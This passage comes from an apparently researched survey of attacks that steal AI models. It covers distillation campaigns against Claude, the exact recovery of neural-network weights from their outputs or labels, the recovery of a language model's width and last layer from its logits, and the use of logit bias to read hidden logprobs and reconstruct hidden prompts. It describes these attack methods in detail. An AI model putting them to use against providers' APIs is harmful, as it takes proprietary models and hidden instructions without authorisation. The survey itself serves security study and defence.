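Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because Anthropic's February post describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records. The company based its attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it is a competitor and supports restricting chip exports to China, a policy it says distillation undermines.

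It is also hard to tell how much the accused companies gained. The advisory calls distillation the core of their development strategy, but a count of exchanges does not show how much a model improved by training on them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 392,702 queries that Krishna and colleagues used to copy one narrow classifier, though a model learns far more from a long worked answer than from a label. The companies also started with capable models of their own, as the BERT attackers did.

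The legal complaint is mostly about access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says that the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Its February post does not argue that training on another model's answers is unlawful in itself. Both Anthropic and the US agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The allegations in ClawBeat's summary also include stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which would be a legal problem even if distillation is lawful.

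In 2026, outsiders were also able to obtain reasoning traces through APIs meant to hide them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) cites the company's figure of a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. Yang Liang reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% and says Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts.

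These figures presumably cover only the distillers that Anthropic can identify. A company can also avoid querying the API by buying other people's conversations with a model from resellers. Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

### What a substitute does not reveal

Training a substitute does not recover the target's parameters or hyperparameters. The attacker chooses the copy's architecture and training settings, which can be quite different from the target's. Orekondy and colleagues tested two types of image network, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, and found that each copied the other about equally well. A successful copy is therefore weak evidence of which type the target was. Applying Wang and Gong's attack to a copy's weights could at best reveal how the attacker had trained the copy.

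An accurate copy may not match its target closely. When Orekondy and colleagues queried the object classifier with its own training images, the copy was 82.6% accurate and the target 78.8%. The two must have disagreed on at least 3.8% of the test images, because the copy got that many more right.

Copies disagree with their targets much more on unusual inputs. Krishna and colleagues' copy of a passage-answering model had an agreement score of 86.6 with its target on real questions, but 59.2 on new Wikipedia-based queries, even though it had trained on queries of that kind. With random words, the score was 50.5. Models trained on the original data with different random seeds agreed with one another even less, scoring 53.0 on the Wikipedia-based queries and 41.2 on random words. The original training data did not determine how a model should answer nonsense, so a copy could disagree with its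 target there and still be good at the task. To match the target on every input, an attacker would have to reconstruct the network, which researchers have managed only for small networks.

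## Recovering a small neural network exactly, 2019 to 2026

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a neural network with sigmoid activations determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the neurons. Practical attacks that reconstruct a network from its outputs date from 2019 and mostly target ReLU networks, because each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the network's output.

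### What a bend reveals

Take a network with a single ReLU neuron, which replaces a negative input with zero:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1)

The output is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The bend is where 2x − 1 crosses zero, so its position gives the ratio of the offset to the weight, −1/2. The change in slope gives the product of the weight going in and the weight going out, 2 × 3 = 6. No query can reveal how 6 splits into 2 and 3, because 6 · max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 6x − 3) are the same function. The attacker doesn't need to know, since any split gives an exact copy.

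Finding the bend takes only a few queries. Querying two very close inputs gives the slope at a point. At x = 0 the value and slope are both zero, so the graph there follows the line y = 0. At x = 1 the value is 3 and the slope is 6, so the graph follows y = 6x − 3. These lines cross at x = 0.5, where y = 0. If the target's output there is also zero, there is almost certainly just one bend between the two points, at x = 0.5. Otherwise there are several, and the attacker halves the interval and repeats the test.

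With more inputs, the slope along each of them changes at the same bend. For 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1), it changes by 6 along x₁ and by −12 along x₂, so the second weight is −2 times the first. These ratios determine the neuron's weights up to a common multiple. The size of the multiple is irrelevant, but its sign matters, and a bend does not show it:

3 · max(0, 2x − 1) = 3 · max(0, 1 − 2x) + (6x − 3)

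A neuron and its mirror image bend at the same place by the same amount, and their outputs differ only by a straight line. When there is only one neuron, the attacker can tell which of the two it is by seeing which side is flat. In a larger network, the other neurons add slopes on both sides, so the attacker has to work out each neuron's sign separately.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists changes besides rescaling and reordering neurons that no query can detect, such as merging two identical neurons or removing one whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. It also points out that the attacker gains a lot by choosing the inputs, since even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a fixed collection of inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

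### From gradients to outputs, 2019 and 2020

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues assumed the attacker could see gradients, which some tools return to explain a prediction. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient stays constant until the input crosses a bend, and then jumps. In the two-input example, the jump is (6, −12), so one gradient from each side of the bend gives all the neuron's weight ratios at once.

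Most APIs return no gradients, so Jagielski and colleagues estimated them from the outputs for pairs of nearby inputs. This made the attack practical but less precise. If the inputs are too close, rounding obscures the difference between the outputs, and if they are too far apart, another bend may lie between them. David Rolnick and Konrad Körding described a method for deeper networks at about the same time, but their implementation recovered only the first two layers.

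*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the problem as code-breaking. A cipher is a function with a secret key, designed to resist attackers who choose inputs and study the outputs. A neural network is a function with secret weights, but nobody designs it to resist such attacks, so the researchers thought it would be very surprising if it did. In the table, each network's name gives the number of inputs, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and the number of outputs. The earlier attack is Jagielski and colleagues' in the first two rows and Rolnick and Körding's in the next two.

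| Network | Parameters | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: largest weight error | 2020 attack: queries | 2020 attack: largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 301,000 | 0.3 | 602,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.3 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
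| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | – | – | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | – | – | 371,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Recovering the largest network, a digit classifier, took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter, compared with one per parameter for logistic regression. At Google's minimum price in 2016, those queries would have cost about $1,500, far more than training such a small network.

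The attack recovers the layers in order, starting from the input. Once it has the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any query and treat them as the inputs to the second. A bend may come from a neuron in any layer, so the attack analyses every bend as if it belonged to the current layer and keeps the results that recur. Bends from the same neuron in the current layer give the same ratios, while bends from deeper layers give unrelated numbers. For any one query, about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attack must combine several bends to recover all of a neuron's ratios.

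Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. The attack therefore uses extra queries to double the number of correct bits in each layer before moving to the next.

The attack could recover the neurons' signs quickly only in networks that narrow sharply from layer to layer. In other networks, it had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

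### Signs and depth, 2023 to 2025

Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to test each neuron's sign separately. The attacker starts at an input where the neuron switches between active and inactive, then nudges the input both ways along the direction that affects this neuron most. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is active.

In the one-neuron example, suppose the rest of the network adds a slope of 1. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the output by 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, while lowering it to 0.4 changes the output by −0.1. The larger change is on the right, so the neuron is active there. If the rest of the network has a slope of −5 instead, the changes are 0.1 and 0.5, and the test gives the wrong sign. The attack therefore repeats the test at 200 of the neuron's bends, where the rest of the network has different slopes, and takes a majority vote.

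With this test and a special method for the last hidden layer, the researchers found the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons in an image classifier in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The network had about 1.25 million parameters in eight hidden layers. Its accuracy was only 52% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while the best models reached 99.5%. More importantly, the test assumed that the attacker already had the correct weight ratios.

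*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that, once sign recovery is fast, finding the ratios takes most of the time. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the paper's attack found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours, even when given the earlier layers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced such failures to two causes. In deeper layers, the attacker's equations are often not independent enough to determine the ratios, so the earlier method returned wrong ones. The method also treated some bends from later layers as bends from the current one.

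Their corrected attack was the first to recover both ratios and signs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. Their main targets had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The attack took less than two hours and about 300 million queries on a digit classifier with about 6,800 parameters. Those queries would cost about $150,000 at Google's 2016 price. The classifier has a fifteenth as many parameters as the largest network from 2020, but the attack used a hundred times as many queries because the classifier has eight hidden layers instead of one.

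The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, but about a quarter of inputs depended on at least one of the missing weights. The percentage is misleadingly high because more than 90% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the fifth layer, the attack recovered 85%. When the layers were 16 neurons wide, it stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it could find only 12 neurons and recovered them imprecisely.

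Deep networks that use some variants of ReLU may be easier to attack than those that use ReLU itself. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero, so an inactive neuron still passes on some information. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), an attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a Leaky ReLU network, but none in the same layer of a ReLU network. The attack had privileged access to the targets' gradients, internal values and parameters, so the experiment compares the activation functions but doesn't show what a realistic attacker could recover.

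### Exact recovery from labels

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that returning only the label would easily break their attack. That held for about four years. The border between two classes also bends when a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can trace the border using labels. Suppose that a network gives the label "positive" whenever

x₂ − 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − 1)

is above zero. The border runs along x₂ = 0 until x₁ = 0.5, then turns and follows x₂ = 6x₁ − 3. The attacker can find points on it by binary search, as Lowd and Meek did in 2005, and follow it to the bend. As with a linear classifier, labels cannot reveal the overall scale of the output.

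Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. It took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. A month later, Carlini, Shamir and others published *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether such extraction takes polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the slowest step, sorting the bends by neuron, by several orders of magnitude. Its attack also works on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

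By September 2026, the whole label-only attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The copies matched the target's answers on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack missed only neurons that were never or almost never active.

Defences designed against exact recovery are also recent. Kurian and Aysu proposed what they called the first, which changes how the network is trained. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on it.

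### Smooth activations and transformer blocks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered ReLU the one assumption that their attack could not do without. Many language models use smooth activations instead, such as SiLU, which multiplies its input s by 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A smooth function has no bends, but an attacker can use its other regularities. Consider

F(x) = 2x + x · SiLU(x)

where the attacker wants the weight 2 and the second term gets in the way. Dividing F(0.1) by 0.1 gives 2.0525. The second term is almost the same for 0.1 and −0.1, so taking half the difference between the two outputs nearly cancels it, and the estimate improves to 2.0025. Using 0.01 and −0.01 gives 2.000025. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) applies this comparison of opposite inputs to gated feed-forward networks, the part of many language models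 in which SiLU appears.

Recent work also studies how to recover attention, which lets a model combine information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) mostly treats a single attention head, in a setting it describes as "somewhat simplified". *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the problem to several heads working in parallel.

In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, put these parts together. A transformer language model is a stack of blocks, each with attention, a feed-forward network, normalisation, and residual connections that add a layer's input to its output. Their attack sees only the final token's vector as it leaves the block, so it has to separate the parts itself:

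1. Send a single token. With nothing else to attend to, attention reduces to multiplication by one matrix, the sum of the heads' contributions. In the SiLU version, small opposite inputs reveal this matrix in the way just described.
2. Use the matrix to calculate what enters the feed-forward network, and fit that network's weights to its inputs and outputs.
3. Send sequences of several tokens, chosen so that the heads respond differently, and separate the heads.
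4. Adjust all the weights together to match the outputs of the whole block.

The largest target had 1,049,088 parameters and worked on vectors of 256 numbers. The attack needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter at this size, but each answer contained 256 numbers, so the attack used roughly 67 to 120 numbers per parameter. The targets were synthetic blocks, not parts of a trained language model.

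### How far these attacks are from a commercial language model

In their 2024 paper on language models, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the ReLU attacks could not work on production systems. These systems accept tokens instead of continuous numbers, use activations other than ReLU, contain components that the attacks could not handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

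Other activations and components no longer rule out exact recovery, at least in a single block. Attacking a stack of blocks is harder because each block's output feeds into the next. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues on small synthetic transformers with several layers. But that attacker sees the final internal vector of every token, and the target computes with 128-bit numbers, while production models often use 16 bits or fewer.

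Low precision is less of an obstacle than it was. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time ReLU attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic because they depend on tiny differences between outputs. Zheng and colleagues' attack also worked on blocks that ran in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. The copy's outputs differed from the target's by at most 0.11% in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16, close to the largest gaps between neighbouring numbers in those formats (about 0.1% and 0.8%). However, their attacker receives the block's whole output vector, whereas a language-model API returns at most a few logprobs, calculated after the last block.

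Size remains a large obstacle. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 167,000 times as many as Zheng and colleagues' largest block. Even if their method kept its best rate of 0.26 queries per parameter, extracting a model of that size would take about 45 billion queries. Results on ReLU networks suggest that the work required would grow much faster than that as layers are added.

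The newest attacks have made no progress on token inputs. Every method in this section depends on changing the input by small, controlled amounts, but a customer can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker can submit any vector of real numbers in place of a token. Even image services could block some of these attacks, since an ordinary image file has only 256 levels for each colour of a pixel, while Liu and colleagues searched input values from −1,000 to 1,000.

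Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses extraction without that knowledge, but for convolutional image networks. The 2024 attack on language models doesn't require the attacker to know the architecture or make small changes to the input, because it starts from the last layer instead of the first.

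## Why a language model's logits reveal its width and last layer, 2024

The last layer of a language model is a matrix that turns a vector into a much longer one, and an outsider who sees enough of the longer vectors can work out the length of the shorter one. In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, and Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California each published an attack based on this. Both attacks exploit a limitation that other researchers had described in 2017 while trying to make language models more accurate.

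### The softmax bottleneck

Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector g of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension or width. The output matrix W has one row of h numbers for each of the m tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying each row by the hidden vector gives that token's logit, so the whole list of logits is

z = Wg

A language model's width is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. The LLaMA models of 2023 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes this as the common design.

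The following model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2. The last three columns give the logits for three prompts and the hidden vector each prompt produces.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1: g = (1, 0) | Prompt 2: g = (0, 1) | Prompt 3: g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

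The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, because the hidden vectors are related in the same way and multiplying by W preserves such combinations. For every prompt, C's logit is the sum of A's and B's, and D's is −2 times C's. The lists of four logits therefore all lie on one plane in four-dimensional space.

The general proof takes two lines. Let the columns of H be the hidden vectors for n prompts, and the columns of Q the resulting lists of logits. Then

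Q = WH
rank(Q) ≤ h

The second line follows from the first because every column of Q is a linear combination of the h columns of W. The rank of Q is exactly h if W and H both have rank h, which Carlini and colleagues consider very likely when the attacker sends enough random prompts. The logits of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space.

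Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limitation in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They proved that if a table of the true log-probabilities of every word in every context has rank greater than h + 1, no choice of weights can make the model's probabilities correct in every context. They suspected that the rank for natural language is very high. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could cover all such differences.

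They also measured the rank of real models' outputs. A model with a width of 400 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words produced logprobs of rank 400. A model that averaged the probabilities from 15 softmaxes reached a rank of 9,981 and predicted text better, although training took two to three times as long. The first measurement was in effect the 2024 attack, applied to a model whose width the researchers already knew.

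### Why logprobs are enough

APIs usually return logprobs, which are logits minus a constant, and the constant differs from prompt to prompt. In the example it is 1.883 for the first two prompts and 2.362 for the third, which gives these logprobs:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.883 | −1.883 | −0.362 |
| B | −1.883 | −0.883 | −3.362 |
| C | −0.883 | −0.883 | −1.362 |
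| D | −3.883 | −3.883 | −4.362 |

Twice the first column minus the second now gives 0.117, −2.883, −0.883 and −3.883, each 0.479 higher than the corresponding value in the third column. The rank has risen from 2 to 3. It cannot rise further, because the constants only move a list in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the general limit for logprobs as h + 1.

Subtracting the average from each list of logprobs, as Finlayson and colleagues do, removes the constant and with it the extra dimension. The centred logprobs equal the logits the model would produce with a matrix W̄, which is W with each column's average subtracted, so the two-line proof also applies to W̄. In the example, the columns of W already average zero, so centring the logprobs recovers the original logits exactly. With other models the attacker recovers W̄ instead of W, but the two matrices give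 the same probabilities.

### Counting the dimensions

To find the width, an attacker sends n different prompts, with n larger than any plausible width. The attacker then puts the logits or centred logprobs in a matrix and estimates its rank from where its singular values drop.

The three lists in the example have singular values of about 4.29, 1.89 and 0, so the width is 2. Two lists would not have been enough, because they would have given two non-zero values and no drop, and the attacker could not have known whether another prompt would add a third non-zero value.

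Carlini and colleagues show the same effect on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Every answer added a new dimension when they used 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, but the number of significant singular values stayed at 2,048 when they used 2,560 or 3,072. Finlayson and colleagues recommend collecting about 1,000 more answers than the model's width.

The attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, where h is the model's width, because these have the same rank as the full lists except in unlikely cases. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is about 4% of the vocabulary. Using fewer tokens saves a lot of money on commercial APIs, where the attacker has to reconstruct the logits a few at a time.

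This holds however the model calculates the hidden vector. Attention, smooth activations and dozens of layers affect where in the subspace a logit vector falls, but they cannot move it outside.

The attack requires more outputs than hidden dimensions. A digit classifier with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer has ten logits, so a matrix of its logit vectors has rank at most 10, and an attacker cannot recover the layer's width from it. Language models are vulnerable because they output one logit per vocabulary token, and their vocabularies are usually much larger than their hidden dimensions.

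### Recovering the last layer up to an unknown matrix

The same answers also reveal most of W. In the example, an attacker could write the logits for prompts 1 and 3 side by side as the columns of a matrix:

| Token | True row of W | Attacker's row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) |

The attacker's matrix is WG, where G is a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors, (1, 0) and (2, −1). The attacker sees the product but not G.

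Any h independent answers would do, but Carlini and colleagues use all n of them to reduce the effect of rounding errors. The calculation that produces the singular values, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix of answers into three parts, Q = UΣVᵀ. Σ holds the h significant singular values, and the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1. Since Q is also WH, multiplying both expressions by V gives

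UΣ = WHV = WG

with G = HV, an h-by-h matrix. The attacker calculates UΣ from the answers and so has W up to G.

Further queries cannot identify G completely. A model with the output matrix WG and the hidden vector G⁻¹g gives exactly the same logits as the original, because G and G⁻¹ cancel. For prompt 2, the hidden vector (0, 1) becomes (2, −1), and the attacker's matrix turns it into 0, 1, 1 and −2, as before. Carlini and colleagues prove that such a model exists for the common transformer designs. In the simplest case, without normalisation, one multiplies the weights that produce each block's output by G⁻¹ and the weights that take in the next block's input by G, so the changes cancel throughout the network.

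Normalisation reduces this freedom because it fixes the length of each vector. G can still be a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged, but it can't stretch some directions more than others. In principle, an attacker could therefore recover W up to a rotation or reflection. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries, or some 2% of the model's weights. An unrestricted G would leave 16.8 million numbers undetermined, equivalent to 13% of W's entries. Limiting G to rotations and reflections roughly halves that number.

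The method for getting this far relies on the fact that normalised hidden vectors all lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose points satisfy

xᵀAx = 1

where x is a list of logits written in h coordinates within the output subspace. (A model whose normalisation layer adds a fixed vector needs a slightly longer equation, because its ellipsoid is off centre.) Each answer gives one linear equation in the entries of A, and A then determines W up to a rotation or reflection. But A has h(h + 1)/2 different entries, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, and the time to solve for them can grow with the sixth power of the width. Carlini and colleagues made the method work on Pythia-14M, a tiny model, and regard it as prohibitively expensive for large ones.

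Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could in principle find W itself if the provider stores its weights at low precision. Many production models use only 4 or 8 bits per weight, so each weight can take only 16 or 256 values. Almost any wrong choice of G would produce a matrix with entries outside those values, so the attacker could rule it out. The general problem is NP-hard, though, and the paper does not attempt it.

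Some properties of the model don't depend on G. If a token's row in W is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, with positive weights that sum to one, its logit is the same average of their logits and can never be the highest. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore never pick that one. Multiplying by G preserves these averages, so an attacker can look for such tokens in WG. Finlayson and colleagues propose using this to find inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly, but leave it to future work.

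### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested both parts of the attack on six open models, whose widths and weights they could check. To measure the error in W, they found the matrix that brought the stolen layer closest to the true one, then calculated the root-mean-square difference between their entries. As a baseline, they give an error of 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

| Model | True width | Stolen width | Error in W | Baseline error ÷ error in W |
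|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 | 670 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 | 400 |

The paper's text gives an improvement of 100 to 500 times over the baseline, but the two GPT-2 models fall outside that range. The ratios are rough because the paper gives one baseline for six models, but even the worst result is far better than guessing.

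Finlayson and colleagues tested the width-recovery attack on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, using single-token prompts. In every case, the singular values dropped exactly at the true width.

The attack clearly got the width wrong for only one model, GPT-2 Small. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts, which varied in only 757 directions. When they ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were so weak that rounding had hidden them at lower precision. The attack had therefore correctly counted the dimensions that the model was using in practice.

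The attack can therefore return a width lower than the one in the model's specification. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built an artificial example in which the difference is much larger. The model has a width of 64, but its hidden vectors span only 40 dimensions, so the attack returns 40 with no sign of an error. The results on the larger models in the table suggest that this is uncommon in real models. Faulty data makes the estimate too high instead, because each corrupted answer can add a dimension.

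The width can still be recovered when a model's weights are less precise or its logits are noisy. Carlini and colleagues reduced the weights of LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and each time found the same width with the same number of queries. Khilar added random noise to the logits of another small artificial model, also with a width of 64. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values still gave the correct width, though the ratio had fallen to 2.6. The estimate of W was more sensitive, with an error that grew in proportion to the noise.

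The singular values can also show which kind of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the hidden vector's entries from each entry before rescaling, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm only rescales. Models with LayerNorm usually then add a fixed vector, which hides the loss because the logit vectors again span the full number of dimensions. Subtracting one logit vector from the others cancels the fixed vector, so the differences span one dimension fewer.

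Carlini and colleagues removed the shift by subtracting the average answer from each answer. The measured width then fell by one for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12B, which use LayerNorm. It did not change for LLaMA 7B, which uses RMSNorm, or for Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with added fixed vectors and so might have given a false result.

### A predecessor that assumed a public encoder

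Carlini and colleagues describe their method for recovering W as quite similar to the one in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). That earlier attack targets text classifiers with a public encoder, such as BERT, followed by a private last layer. The encoder turns a text into a vector y, and the last layer gives each class i a logit aᵢ·y + bᵢ.

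Because the encoder is public, the attacker can run it and calculate y for any text. Each query then gives linear equations in which only the last layer is unknown:

ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·y + (bᵢ − b₁)

This is a softmax regression with the encoder's vector in place of the input features. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so 769 independent queries are enough to find all the differences between the classes' weights. The queries can be ordinary sentences, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from normal use.

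The results depended on whether the developer had left the encoder unchanged or fine-tuned it along with the last layer. The table shows the results for the standard size of BERT on two of the tasks that Krishna and colleagues used.

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | Unchanged | 769 | 75% | 100% |
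| | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Unchanged | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The attack copied a classifier perfectly when the encoder was unchanged, but those classifiers were poor. An accuracy of 43% is not much better than guessing among three classes, and few developers would sell such a model. Fine-tuning made the classifiers much more accurate but left the attacker with only approximate values for y. On sentiment, the copy still agreed with the target on 83% of inputs, about ten percentage points below what Krishna and colleagues' method achieved with 67,349 queries.

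Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a copy on the target's answers, as Krishna and colleagues had, and used the copy's encoder to calculate y before solving for the last layer. With several thousand queries or more, this was more accurate than training alone in 17 of 18 combinations of task and model, but by at most three percentage points. With about 1,000 to 1,500 queries, training alone usually did better.

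The 2021 attacker knows the vectors that enter the last layer and can solve for its weights, apart from a shift common to all the classes. Carlini and colleagues' attacker does not know these vectors and so cannot determine G, but the attack works even when every layer of the model is private. The 2021 attack could not have found a secret width, because its targets had only a few classes.

### Why the attack stops at one layer

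Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer below, because the operations there are non-linear. Khilar argues that the outputs lack some of the necessary information, so a better algorithm would not be enough. In Khilar's artificial model, the hidden vector comes from a feed-forward layer with 32 neurons. An attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights leading into those neurons without affecting any output. Adding two identical neurons whose effects cancel would not change the outputs either, so an attacker cannot even learn from the logits how many neurons the layer has.

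The first of these results depends heavily on how Khilar built the model. The layer's inputs have 64 entries but vary in only 8 dimensions, so weights that respond only to the other 56 don't affect the output. The 1,792 hidden weights are exactly 56/64 of the total. If the inputs had varied in all 64 dimensions, none of the weights would have been hidden in this way. The example shows that a layer can be impossible to recover, but it doesn't measure how much of a trained language model is protected in this way.

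## Reading full logits through a restricted API, and the results on commercial models, 2023 to 2024

To find a width of 4,096, an attacker needs the logits of more than 4,096 tokens for each of more than 4,096 prompts. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows that its chat API then returned at most the top five logprobs per token position. But the API accepted a logit bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request, and it calculated the logprobs after adding the bias. A customer could therefore push almost any token into the top five and read its logprob.

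### Searching for one logit at a time

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, described a way to use the bias to recover logits without seeing any logprobs. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so that the API always returns the most likely token. Suppose that "red" is the top token, with a logit of 5, and "green" has a logit of 1. A bias of 3 raises the logit of "green" to 4, and the API still returns "red". A bias of 5 raises it to 6, and the API returns "green". The gap between the two original logits must therefore be between 3 and 5, and a binary search narrows it down to 4. Repeating the search for every token gives all the logits relative to the top one.

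This takes a lot of queries. Each one halves the interval, so finding a gap of up to 100 to the nearest millionth takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. (Finlayson and colleagues give a figure of 800,000, but they use a base-10 logarithm where a binary search needs base 2.)

Morris and colleagues wanted the probabilities so they could recover hidden prompts, such as the instructions a developer places before a user's message. They trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B, an open model. It recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2. Many of its mistakes were close to the original prompt. For example, it turned a question about the "Charles 'Chick' Evans Memorial Scholarship" into one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

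The attack worked poorly unless it had almost the entire list of probabilities, so a top-five list would have been of little use. Much of the information about a prompt is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in random samples. On a simulated API the researchers built around Llama 2, the binary search recovered useful probabilities in fewer queries than sampling did. They did not test the search on a commercial service.

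### Comparing tokens with a reference

An attacker who can see logprobs does not need to search. Morris and colleagues gave a method that takes about one query per token when the API returns the top two logprobs. Carlini and colleagues developed faster versions for APIs that return the top five.

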